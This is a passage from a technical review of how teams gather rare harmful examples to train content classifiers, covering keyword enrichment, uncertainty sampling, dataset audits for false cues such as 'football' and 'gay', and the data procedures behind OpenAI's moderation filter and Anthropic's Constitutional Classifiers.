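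Enrichment by keywords could cause the same problem. If every harmless example in the training set is a fight that ends without an injury, the classifier has no labelled examples of ordinary scenes, such as people eating breakfast. But the consequences depend on prevalence. The most precise of these models found a fifth of the duplicates with a precision of 3.5%, which means it wrongly matched only about three in 100,000 non-duplicate pairs. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 2.4%, as in Redwood's stories, its precision would be above 99%. Redwood could also tolerate rejecting harmless snippets, and if its initial set was mostly random, that set included many ordinary scenes.

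Mussmann and colleagues then compared ways of choosing about 232,000 pairs to label. Their version of BERT represents each question separately and scores a pair by how similar the two representations are, which lets a program quickly find the most promising pairs among billions. For uncertainty sampling, they first labeled the 2,048 pairs that the pretrained model represented as most similar, then labeled more pairs in rounds of increasing size.

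| How the training pairs were chosen | Duplicates among them | Average precision on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 2.8% |
| Original dataset | 124,625 | 15.4% |
| Most similar pairs, chosen once | 16,422 | 25.1% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 87,594 | 32.5% |
| Random duplicates and random non-duplicates, in the same numbers as uncertainty sampling | 87,594 | 19.0% |

The original dataset contains the most duplicates but comes fourth out of five. The last row is the most informative, although no team could use its method, because it requires knowing the labels in advance. It has exactly as many positives as uncertainty sampling, and they are a fair sample of the class, but it does much worse, so uncertainty sampling must have gained from its choice of negatives. Pairs near the decision boundary helped the classifier on this task, but apparently not on hate speech.

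The advantage of uncertainty sampling may not carry over to another model. Mussmann and colleagues also trained a standard version of BERT, which reads both questions together. Its average precision was 8.9% when it was trained on the pairs that uncertainty sampling had collected, and 16.4% when it was trained on the random duplicates and non-duplicates. A labelled dataset often stays in use longer than the classifier used to select it, so a team that expects to replace its model has a reason to include some texts that no model selected.

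Uncertainty sampling also recovered from a poor start in one run, where Mussmann and colleagues used the original dataset as the initial set. Nearly half of that dataset was positive, so the first classifier's scores were much too high, and almost all the pairs it was uncertain about were non-duplicates. The early rounds found few new duplicates, but later rounds corrected the scores, and the final result was about as good as with the usual initial set.

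The starting data had the wrong proportions but, unlike in the hate speech experiment, wasn't missing a known part of the class. Finding duplicates was also easier, because the pretrained model already placed many of them close together. Of the pairs it scored as most similar, 7% were duplicates, compared with about one in 300,000 of all training pairs. Uncertainty sampling seems to work well when the classifier can already rank positives reasonably well, as with duplicate questions and news, and badly when it can't. Mussmann and colleagues measured only the class as a whole, so some kinds of duplicate may have gone unfound.

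### The "no free lunch" argument

Shlegeris's "no free lunch" argument, from his September 2021 post for Redwood Research, concerns a later stage, when a team has a fairly good classifier and wants to find its remaining mistakes. Suppose a filter accepts 10,000 snippets, 40 of which are injurious. A second model flags 100 of the accepted snippets as suspicious, and 20 of those are injurious. Labelling the flagged snippets finds one injury for every five labels, instead of one for every 250 when labelling accepted snippets at random. But the team could also make the deployed filter reject every snippet the second model flags. That would stop half of the missed injuries without any labels, though it would also reject 80 more harmless snippets.

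Shlegeris applied the argument to a method that looks more specific to his project. If the classifier rejects 99 completions of a prompt and accepts the hundredth, it may be unusually likely to be wrong about that one. A team could send such completions to labellers, but it could also program the filter to become stricter after every rejection.

His exception for snippets that the classifier only just accepts depends on the classifier's scores. If they are calibrated, a snippet scored as 99.1% likely to be safe is nine times as likely to be a mistake as one scored at 99.9%. Labelling the first kind is therefore a better use of money, and a further check would not improve the filter because it already uses the score.

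Shlegeris makes the first of the two main replies himself, which is that methods too slow to deploy can still be used in training. Running several models on each of up to 100 completions for one prompt takes a lot of compute, so a team can instead run the extra models once, during training, and use them to choose texts for labelling or to train a single model to imitate their combined judgement.

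The second is that labels add information. In the example, the second model can't tell the 20 injurious snippets from the 80 harmless ones, so a veto rejects them all. People who label the snippets can tell them apart, and a classifier that learns the difference from their labels can reject only the injurious ones. The paper had argued against training a model to produce snippets that fool the classifier, because a team able to do so could have built a better classifier to begin with. Filan objected to Ziegler that people would label the resulting snippets, which would give the classifier new information. Ziegler conceded that the paper's reasoning was perhaps "a little bit overstated" and that such a model might be a good way to explore. He still doubted that a model starting with the same knowledge as the classifier could reliably find its failures.

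The argument doesn't apply to Redwood's keyword rules because they matched the author's original sentence, and the deployed filter may have no such sentence to check in a new story. The team could apply the same rules to the generator's sentences, but they would probably add little to what the classifier had already learned.

The only direct evidence from the project is slight. Ziegler told Filan that the team at one point had people label snippets on which several classifiers disagreed. The classifiers started from the same pretrained model but were trained on different subsets of the data with different settings. He called this "more sample-efficient", meaning the classifier improved more per label. He gave no figures, and said the gain wasn't noteworthy enough to include in the paper. A small gain is about what one would expect if the argument is mostly right and labels also add some information.

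### Effects on the labels themselves

All these methods assume that labels are equally reliable no matter which texts a team selects. That is doubtful for uncertainty sampling, because people often find it hard to label the texts a classifier is unsure about. Attenberg and Provost note that finding clear examples of hate speech on the web may take less effort than reading a borderline page carefully enough to classify it.

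The experiment on duplicate questions suggests how much wrong labels can matter near the boundary. Mussmann and colleagues had no human label for most pairs, so they assumed that a pair was not a duplicate unless the existing labels implied that it was. They then read 50 similar pairs that their best classifier had apparently matched by mistake. Only 32% were real mistakes, and the rest were duplicates that had been given the wrong label. Allowing for these wrong labels raised their estimate of the classifier's precision from 55% to 79%, at a threshold that finds a fifth of the duplicates. Human labellers should make fewer errors than this automatic rule, but their errors are also likely to be concentrated among the texts that uncertainty sampling selects.

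Enrichment also changes the mix of texts that labellers read. Redwood's labellers did not know where a snippet came from, but they could have noticed that injuries appeared in one in ten snippets in the enriched training data and only one in 41 in the unselected test data. If people's idea of what counts as an injury shifts with how often they see clear cases, they may label the same bruise differently in the two sets. The classifier would then appear to make mistakes on borderline test snippets when it was only applying the standard from its training data. A team can check for this with little extra work by placing the same borderline snippets in both batches and comparing the labels.

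## Audits of datasets collected by keyword

Silcock and Löwe had removed the missing hate speech themselves, so they could measure how much of it active learning recovered. A team that collects texts by keyword usually doesn't know what its rules missed, but other researchers can look for signs of these gaps in the finished dataset. Abusive language suits such audits because researchers in that field have long used keywords to find rare positives and have published the labelled texts.

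An auditor first groups datasets by how their creators collected the texts, and trains the same kind of classifier on each. The auditor then lists the words most strongly associated with the positive label. Swear words are expected in a dataset of abuse, but a word such as "football" suggests that a classifier could learn to recognise a topic instead. To check, the auditor trains a classifier on one dataset and tests it on another. A large drop in performance suggests that it learned quirks of the first dataset rather than what abuse looks like.

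### Six datasets compared

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) audited six English datasets in *Detection of Abusive Language*. Three began as random samples, and their creators then boosted the share of abuse. One of these, the Kaggle dataset, contains Wikipedia comments, with extra comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Another is the collection of tweets described in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018). For the other three datasets, the creators chose topics that attract abuse. Waseem and Hovy, for example, searched Twitter for words likely to appear alongside abuse, and Kumar and colleagues picked Facebook pages on contentious subjects.

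Wiegand and colleagues merged each dataset's categories into abusive and harmless, and trained FastText, a simple word-based classifier. They also counted the abusive texts that contain a word from a lexicon of abusive words. The last column of the table is an average calculated from their results.

| Dataset | Collection | Texts | Abusive | Abusive texts with an abusive word | F1 on the same dataset | Average F1 on the other five |
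|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Boosted random | 312,737 | 10% | 77% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Founta | Boosted random | 59,357 | 14% | 76% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Razavi | Boosted random | 1,525 | 32% | 65% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Warner | By topic | 3,438 | 14% | 51% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Waseem | By topic | 16,165 | 35% | 44% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Kumar | By topic | 15,000 | 58% | 33% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so a classifier that never predicted abuse would still score about 0.47 on the Kaggle dataset.

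Every classifier scored lower on other datasets than on its own, and the size of the drop doesn't separate topic datasets from boosted random ones. The drop was largest for Waseem and smallest for Kumar, both collected by topic. But these averages cover different test sets, so comparing classifiers on the same test set is more informative. On the Kaggle comments, classifiers trained on the boosted random datasets Founta and Razavi scored 0.85 and 0.72, while those trained on the topic datasets Kumar, Waseem and Warner scored 0.69, 0.61 and 0.55. Dataset size does not explain the difference, since Razavi has only about a tenth as many texts as Waseem or Kumar. Across the three boosted random datasets, F1 averaged 0.77 for classifiers trained on another boosted random dataset and 0.59 for those trained on a topic dataset. Classifiers trained on one topic dataset and tested on another averaged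 0.58.

The topic datasets also contain more implicit abuse, such as sarcasm and negative stereotypes, which should be harder to recognise because it lacks abusive words. The Warner and Kumar datasets fit this expectation, but FastText scored 0.80 on the Waseem dataset, even though fewer than half of its abusive tweets contain an abusive word.

### Football and three prolific authors

To look for an explanation, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the Waseem and Founta datasets by their pointwise mutual information with abuse, which is the logarithm of how many times more common abuse is among texts containing a word than among all texts. The ten highest-ranked words in the Founta dataset are all insults, slurs or swear words. In the Waseem dataset, they include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of its tweets discuss whether women should commentate on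 football. These words appear almost exclusively in sexist tweets in the dataset, although most people who mention football on Twitter are not being sexist.

To test how such words affect a classifier, Wiegand and colleagues trained one on the Waseem dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but at most 5% were, so at most about one in 14 flags was correct. Deleting 25 topic words from the dataset before training and testing lowered F1 from 0.80 to 0.75. Deleting the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used instead lowered it to 0.76. The classifier kept most of its score in both tests, but the data still contained other biased words.

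The search terms could bias a classifier toward either label. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones, so a filter trained on this dataset might let an abusive tweet through because it mentions gamergate.

Most of the dataset's abusive tweets also come from just three accounts. One wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and the other two wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising one person's favourite phrases and subjects. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of texts from each author, which a team can do without knowing which cues are false.

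The other topic datasets have similar problems. In Warner, "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the words that best predict abuse, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of mentions of "Jew" in Warner occur in abusive texts, although only 14% of its texts are abusive. In Kumar, common Arabic names are strongly associated with abuse.

### A random sample with a boost

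Founta and colleagues wanted more abusive tweets while keeping a random sample. They collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets. They took 70,000 of the remaining tweets at random and added 10,000 that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms and scored below −0.7 on an automated sentiment scale from −1 to 1. Five online workers then judged each tweet as abusive, hateful, normal or spam.

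Founta and colleagues measured the effect of boosting by comparing the 10,000 boosted tweets with 10,000 random ones. Abusive and hateful labels made up almost half of the judgements, and about 4% came from the random tweets. If both figures are shares of the combined 20,000, about 8% of the random tweets and about 90% of the boosted ones were abusive or hateful. Only one tweet in eight in the full dataset was boosted, so these rates would give an overall share of about 18%, close to the 18.5% the paper reports. The paper's wording could also mean that the rates were 4% and almost 50%, but those would give only about 10% overall. Boosting therefore probably slightly more than doubled the overall share of abuse.

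At those rates, boosted tweets, all of which contain an offensive word, supplied about three fifths of all the abusive and hateful judgements. Wiegand and colleagues left open whether the boosted random datasets contain so much explicit abuse because it dominates social media or because labellers notice it more easily. For the Founta dataset, the boosting rule is another explanation, since it could not select insults that contained no listed word. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) later argued in *Implicitly abusive language* that the design of existing datasets makes implicit abuse difficult to learn, and proposed dividing it into subtypes for researchers to tackle separately.

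If the team records which texts it drew at random, it can also use them to estimate the natural prevalence and test a classifier on unselected text. *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019) describes a more flexible version. The researchers drew 500 tweets that automatic tools had marked as abusive or negative and 500 from the remainder. They recorded how much more likely one kind was to be selected than the other, so they could weight the labelled tweets to represent Twitter as a whole. This works because every tweet had some chance of selection, unlike in an ordinary keyword search.

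### How "gay" became a sign of abuse

A list of suspicious words shows that a classifier could learn a false cue, but not how the cue affects the score of a particular text. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw, a Google unit, traced a false cue from the training data to the scores. They had trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia pages where editors discuss articles. People had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The network gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

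The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 640 training comments contained the word and about 370 of those (58%) were toxic, six times the overall rate. This association arose without a keyword search, because people who wrote toxic comments used the word more often.

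In a long comment, other words can outweigh the association. "I am a gay man" has only four other words, none of which is much evidence either way, and toxic comments also tended to be short. The network could use context, so in principle it could have learned to tell an insult from a self-description. But it had only about 270 harmless comments with the word to learn from, and Dixon and colleagues believe that the data wasn't enough for it to learn the distinction.

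Their remedy was to add harmless texts containing the same words. They listed 51 terms for groups of people and identified those most over-represented in toxic comments. For each of these, they added enough harmless text to bring the toxic share down to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths. By the rounded figures above, "gay" alone would need about 3,200 additions. They took all 4,620 added texts from Wikipedia articles and assumed that these were harmless. Of the 1,000 article texts they checked, 99.5% were harmless.

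They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting each term into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". They measured the gap between each term's false positive rate and the rate over all the sentences, then added up the gaps. A classifier with the same false positive rate for every term would score zero. To check whether any extra text would help, they also trained a version with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles.

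| Training data | Total gap in false positive rates | Total gap in false negative rates | ROC AUC, artificial sentences | ROC AUC, ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.1 | 36.7 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| With random article texts | 77.7 | 36.9 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| With harmless texts containing the terms | 52.9 | 30.7 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

The total gap in false positive rates fell by 29% with the matching texts and rose slightly with the random ones, so the reduction was due to the words in the added texts. The totals are too large for one model and 51 terms, so they probably cover all ten training runs of each version. In that case, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 10, which is still a substantial bias. The three versions performed almost equally well on ordinary comments, so a team that tested only on those would have missed both the bias and its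 reduction.

### Supplying the harmless matches

A team that enriches a dataset by keyword also needs its search to supply harmless texts with the same words. A rule like Redwood's for "sliced", which excludes food, can lead a classifier to treat the word as a sign of injury. The team can prevent this by labelling some of the food snippets that the rule would discard. Few of them will describe an injury, but the classifier can learn from them what the word means in other contexts.

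The way a team chooses harmless texts that contain a keyword affects the classifier's scores. Dixon and colleagues added only harmless texts, which lowered the toxic share among texts containing "gay" from about 58% to about 10%. Because they selected the texts by label, a classifier's scores for such texts may be too low, just as upsampling harmful texts makes scores too high. In their test, the added texts did not make the false negative rates more uneven. Wiegand and colleagues recommend drawing random texts that contain the suspicious word, most of which will be harmless. If people label those texts and keep any abusive ones, the correct score for each text stays the same.

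A team can't plan for every false cue in advance. "Football" became one in the Waseem dataset because of the topic of the tweets collected, even though it wasn't a search term. Once the tweets are labelled, the team can easily list the words most associated with the label, then look for harmless uses of any that seem out of place. Wiegand and colleagues warn that adding random tweets with "football", "sport", "commentator" and "announcer" would not fully repair the Waseem dataset, because it contains many other biased words.

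### Detectors on a day of Twitter

An auditor finds only the cues that someone recognises as false, whereas testing a classifier on a representative sample also exposes errors that nobody thought to look for. Tonneau and colleagues did this with *HateDay*, their random sample of tweets from one day in 2022, of which an average of 0.7% were hateful. They ran publicly available detectors, as they stood in August 2024, on the sample and compared the results with those from two more common tests: a large collection of existing academic datasets, and HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to cover known difficulties.

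Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck and 40% on the academic datasets, but only 9.4% on the representative tweets. The table gives the results for the Perspective API, a widely used commercial detector of toxic language that usually did better than the free alternatives.

| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Representative tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
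| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |

Some of this drop would occur even if the academic datasets had no false cues, because precision falls as positives get rarer. Ranking tweets at random would give an average precision of about 0.7% on *HateDay*, so 9.4% is poor but far better than chance. The individual figures are also uncertain because the samples contain few hateful tweets, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India.

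Attacks on political groups were among the most common kinds of hate speech in *HateDay*, and made up 66% of it in German, but few academic datasets focus on them. In ten of the twelve samples, political hate was over-represented among the hateful tweets that the best detector missed. Detectors also did better where the targets covered by academic datasets resembled those of real hate speech, with a correlation of 0.76. Performance did not correlate significantly with the number of labelled texts available. Twelve samples are too few to establish a cause, but the result suggests that covering a broader range of targets may help more than adding more texts.

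A later study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), expanded the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and added a newer language model, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released after the tweets were collected. GPT-5.1 could find most of the hate speech only with very low precision. It received no labelled examples, so a training set built by keyword is unlikely to be the main reason for its errors. Part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the best conventional detectors scored highest, 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Detectors also confused quoting hate speech with expressing it.

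The conventional detectors were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. At the study's average prevalence of 0.29%, flagging that 3.2% would wrongly flag roughly 21 tweets for each hateful one. A platform could not delete tweets on that basis, but human reviewers could use the ranking to decide what to read first.

### Other reasons for a gap between datasets

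Datasets whose creators searched for texts differently usually differ in other ways too, including how they define the target class, which can change the results considerably. The 2026 study found less than half the prevalence of hate speech that *HateDay* reports for the same day. One reason is that the *HateDay* average includes separate samples for four countries, including India, where hate speech was much more common. Another is probably that the 2026 study applied Twitter's policy on hateful conduct, whereas the *HateDay* labellers counted attacks on political groups.

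A detector can also score higher because its training data and the test data define hate speech similarly. On the Nigerian tweets in *HateDay*, a detector made for Nigeria reached an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for the Perspective API. Its training labels followed the guidelines in *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), which the *HateDay* guidelines also drew on. Its advantage may therefore come partly from the shared definition and partly from handling Nigerian English better.

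Datasets also differ in who labelled them. Almost half of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset were from Venezuela and about a tenth were from the United States, although all the tweets were in English. For *HateDay*, the researchers trained three people for each language or country until they agreed closely on practice tweets. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) cites an experiment in which labellers marked fewer tweets in African-American English as abusive after the experimenters drew their attention to the author's dialect and race. If the labellers of two datasets differed in this way, a classifier trained on one dataset and tested on the other would seem to generalise poorly.

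Place and platform also matter. *Stronger Together* (2025) reports that a hate speech detector did badly on social media posts from New Zealand, and attributes this to the training data, a set of tweets published by Davidson and colleagues in 2017. They had selected the tweets using a lexicon of hate speech terms, and labellers judged only 6% of the tweets hateful. The poor performance may be due to the lexicon, but it may also be due to the move from one country's English to another's.

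Razo and Kübler tried to remove this ambiguity by using both collection methods on the same source. They drew samples of 20,000 comments from the Kaggle dataset, some at random and some using topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". They then did the same with 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform. They trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier, and measured F1 for the abusive class.

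| Source | Random sample | Topic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments (Kaggle) | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Abuse was harder to detect in the topic samples from both sources, as Wiegand and colleagues had found. But changing the source made a larger difference than changing the collection method, so some of the differences among the six datasets in the earlier audit probably come from their sources. The choice of topic also mattered. When Razo and Kübler selected only Civil Comments posts that mentioned "Trump", F1 rose to 0.39, higher than for the random sample.

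Their topic words did little to enrich the data. The abusive share rose from 8.1% to 9.3% in Civil Comments and fell from 9.5% to 6.2% in the Wikipedia comments, which the dataset's creators had already enriched with abusive comments. They also tested each classifier on the same kind of sample they trained it on, so the comparison measures how difficult each sample is. It doesn't show how well a classifier trained on a topic sample would do on unselected comments from the same source.

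## How deployed filters obtain rare examples

A company that runs a filter on a live product can find harmful texts in its own traffic if enough people use the product. It still has to separate them from the harmless texts, and its staff may not be able to read them for privacy reasons. Most public information about how companies do this comes from their own papers and announcements, which outsiders can't check against the data.

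### OpenAI's selection procedure

One of the most detailed accounts, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), describes the filter behind OpenAI's moderation service. The filter scores texts for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and separately for the most severe forms of the first three. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats.

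The team chose texts for labelling in three stages, which it repeated as the filter improved:

1. A program drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest version of the filter.
2. Three methods then picked texts from this sample in parallel. One picked at random from the whole sample, and another picked at random from texts that scored above a threshold in some category. The third was uncertainty sampling.
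3. The program pooled the results and sampled from them again, with weights proportional to the square root of the number of texts that shared certain metadata.

The paper doesn't say which metadata the last stage used. If it was the application that sent the text, an application that supplied 10,000 of the pooled texts would get ten times the weight of one that supplied 100, instead of 100 times. This would make the labelled set more varied.

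Two of the three methods depend on the filter's scores, so they can keep missing a kind of self-harm text that the filter confidently scores as harmless, as happened in Attenberg and Provost's newsgroup experiment. Picking from the whole sample at random can find such texts, but slowly. At a prevalence of 0.04%, labeling 1,000 random texts turns up an example of self-harm less than half the time.

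### What the selection gained

Markov and colleagues compared their procedure with purely random sampling. Both methods started from 6,000 labelled public texts. In each of three rounds, the team trained a filter, scored 500,000 production texts with it and chose about 2,000 of them for labelling. The table shows the share of chosen texts that labellers put in each category.

| Category | Random sampling | Selection procedure | Ratio |
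|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Any of these | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 |

Redwood's keyword rules raised the share of injuries only fourfold, although they had to work through prompts and did not need a trained classifier. The ratios for the rarest categories are imprecise because they are based on so few examples. Out of about 6,000 labels (three rounds of 2,000), 0.03% is about two hateful threats and 0.09% is about five texts on self-harm. The selection procedure would have found about 40 and 110 in the same number of labels.

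When tested on about 5,500 production texts, the filter also improved more in every category with the selected texts than with randomly sampled ones, and the paper reports a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories. But if those 5,500 texts were a random sample, only about five involved self-harm, so the result for that category would depend on how the filter ranked those few.

Uncertainty sampling alone made the hate speech classifier worse in Silcock and Löwe's experiment. OpenAI's mixture may have avoided this because the high-scoring texts supplied clear positives and the random ones supplied ordinary negatives. The experiment doesn't test the three methods separately, so this is only a guess.

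Comparisons with another company's filter are harder to interpret because each filter had an advantage on labels that followed its own developer's definitions. On public texts labelled with OpenAI's definitions, OpenAI's filter had an AUPRC of 0.80 for hate and 0.74 for violence, while Jigsaw's Perspective API had 0.69 and 0.52. On Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments, Perspective scored 0.98 for toxicity and OpenAI's filter scored 0.93.

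Rare classes also make it hard to check the labellers. If auditors reviewed random texts, a labeller who marked everything as free of self-harm would agree with them more than 99.9% of the time. OpenAI's auditors instead reviewed ten texts per category that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the filter scored above 50%, and calculated F1 from these. To find wrong labels in the training set, the team split it in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. The team then audited some of the texts where score and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, it had all the texts with such disagreements relabelled.

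### Generated examples and overfitted phrases

The selection procedure needs a filter to produce the first scores, but public datasets had little text on self-harm or graphic violence to train one. Markov and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write the first examples. A template for self-harm specified the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text and the writing level, and the program filled in these details at random for variety. The template also required an unrelated word, such as "camera", and banned the phrase "self-harm", which helps keep the classifier from relying on that phrase.

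Some subcategories were still rare after several rounds of selection. For these, the team gave GPT-3 real examples to imitate and had people label the output, which improved performance. Adding a much larger amount of generated text that people had not labelled, twice the size of the labelled training set, made the filter worse. The team had assumed that GPT-3 produced harmful text whenever the prompt asked for it or contained only harmful examples. This assumption is risky because most of Redwood's GPT-3 paraphrases contained no injury, though Redwood's filtering had contributed to that.

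OpenAI's training data also contained false cues like those audits find in academic datasets. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the filter could classify the phrase alone as hate. Texts containing a hash sign also scored high, probably because many of the hateful examples from academic datasets were short tweets.

To find such phrases, the team had a program delete pieces of each training text as long as the filter's score stayed above 0.8. The remaining text still triggered the filter and averaged 16 characters, down from 722. The team compared these remnants with keyword lists and other companies' filters, and concluded that about 97% were unsafe. That figure may be too high, because keyword lists and other filters can respond to the same false cues. Staff reviewed the other 3% and found that full stops were adding to the scores. Some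 remnants were nearly as long as the original text, which suggests that the filter had memorised it.

To reduce this bias, the team generated contrasting pairs by filling templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, which made a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", which made a harmless one. The filter could no longer rely on "black" or "selfish" alone. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.42 to 0.55. Some bias remained, and the team warns that the filter may still give higher hate scores to text containing the word "gay".

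### Searching around known examples

Once a filter is in use, the traffic that gets past it contains fewer of the examples it has learned to catch. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a Google filter that catches adverts that are offensive only alongside a particular search, such as a "night out" dress shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. The filter's training examples come both from adverts that users saw and from adverts that existing filters had rejected. A new filter trained only on adverts that users saw might never learn what the old ones were catching.

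To find more positives, the team starts from adverts that people have labelled offensive. A program links adverts with similar images or landing pages and spreads the offensive label along the links. The team adds adverts that score above a threshold to the original ones, then uses this larger group to find borderline pairs of searches and adverts. The method can find an offensive image that an advertiser has reused with new wording, which a keyword rule would miss. But it misses offensive adverts that resemble none of the known ones.

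People labelled several thousand of the resulting pairs. A large Gemini model learned from human labels and then labelled millions more pairs to train a smaller model that is fast enough to deploy. The team had already tried oversampling with an earlier filter, but oversampling brought "only marginal benefits" and often amplified mistakes in the few positive labels, which agrees with the experiments on rebalancing.

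The deployed filter removes about one offer in 10,000, after other filters have removed the more obvious cases. In a live test, it let through more than 80% fewer offensive pairs than the earlier filter, at the same false positive rate. A separate Gemini model judged the pairs, so the test could miss errors that both models make. The team gave the judge a different architecture to reduce that risk. The new filter also differed from the old one in its architecture and the source of its labels, so the result doesn't show how much the search for positives contributed.

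### Training data written from rules

For some harms, a developer may have almost no real examples. Anthropic trains its filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons mainly on text that language models write. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted topics. A constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals.

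A language model without the usual safety training writes questions on all these topics, then a harmful and a harmless answer to each. A second model removes any answers that are refusals. The team varies the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and adds harmless questions and answers that it collected from contractors rather than users. If the company's concerns change, it can edit the list and generate new data.

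Because the model writes harmful and harmless answers to the same question, the classifier can't separate them by subject alone. Both also share the generator's style, whereas if the positives were synthetic and all the negatives came from real people, a classifier could learn to recognise machine-written text instead of harmful text. The contractors' harmless texts may reintroduce this problem slightly.

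On real traffic, the classifiers raised the share of conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic notes in its summary that this increase was not statistically significant.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, whose classifiers also learn from synthetic data. They used real conversations to set the thresholds. In several versions, they set the threshold so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They also used a classifier that needs little compute to check everything and a more accurate one to check only what the first flagged. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second classifier.

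The team ran the final system on production traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Even if every flag were correct, the harmful exchanges it can detect would make up only one in 2,000. Some flags are presumably wrong, so the true share is lower, and a random sample would have to be very large to contain enough harmful examples for training. The low flag rate means that the system seldom interrupts ordinary users, but it doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system misses.

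A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons shows how much a synthetic test can leave out. Anthropic developed it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and announced it in August 2025. The NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect user data, so the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, Anthropic then tested the classifier on more than 300 synthetic prompts. It detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%.

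These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, since a miss rate of 5.2% among them produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a false positive rate of almost 4% could still produce no false positives on 80 prompts. At that rate, false positives would far outnumber true positives in real traffic, where Anthropic says conversations about nuclear topics are rare.

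The classifier produced false positives after Anthropic deployed it on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that only discussed the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic says that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data has difficulty capturing. It also reports a true positive, in which the classifier caught test queries from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than a synthetic test, but those queries were also deliberately concerning.

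### Rare conversations with assistants

Companies have begun to publish how often some sensitive conversations occur. The table combines OpenAI's October 2025 estimates for ChatGPT with estimates for Claude from Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

| Assistant | Sign in the conversation | Share of messages or conversations | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
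| ChatGPT | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% of messages | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT | Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.05% of messages | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT | Emotional reliance on the assistant | 0.03% of messages | 0.15% |
| Claude | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations | not given |
| Claude | Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% of conversations | not given |

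The two companies' figures are not comparable because they measure different things in different units. A conversation can contain many messages, so a share of conversations is usually higher than a share of messages.

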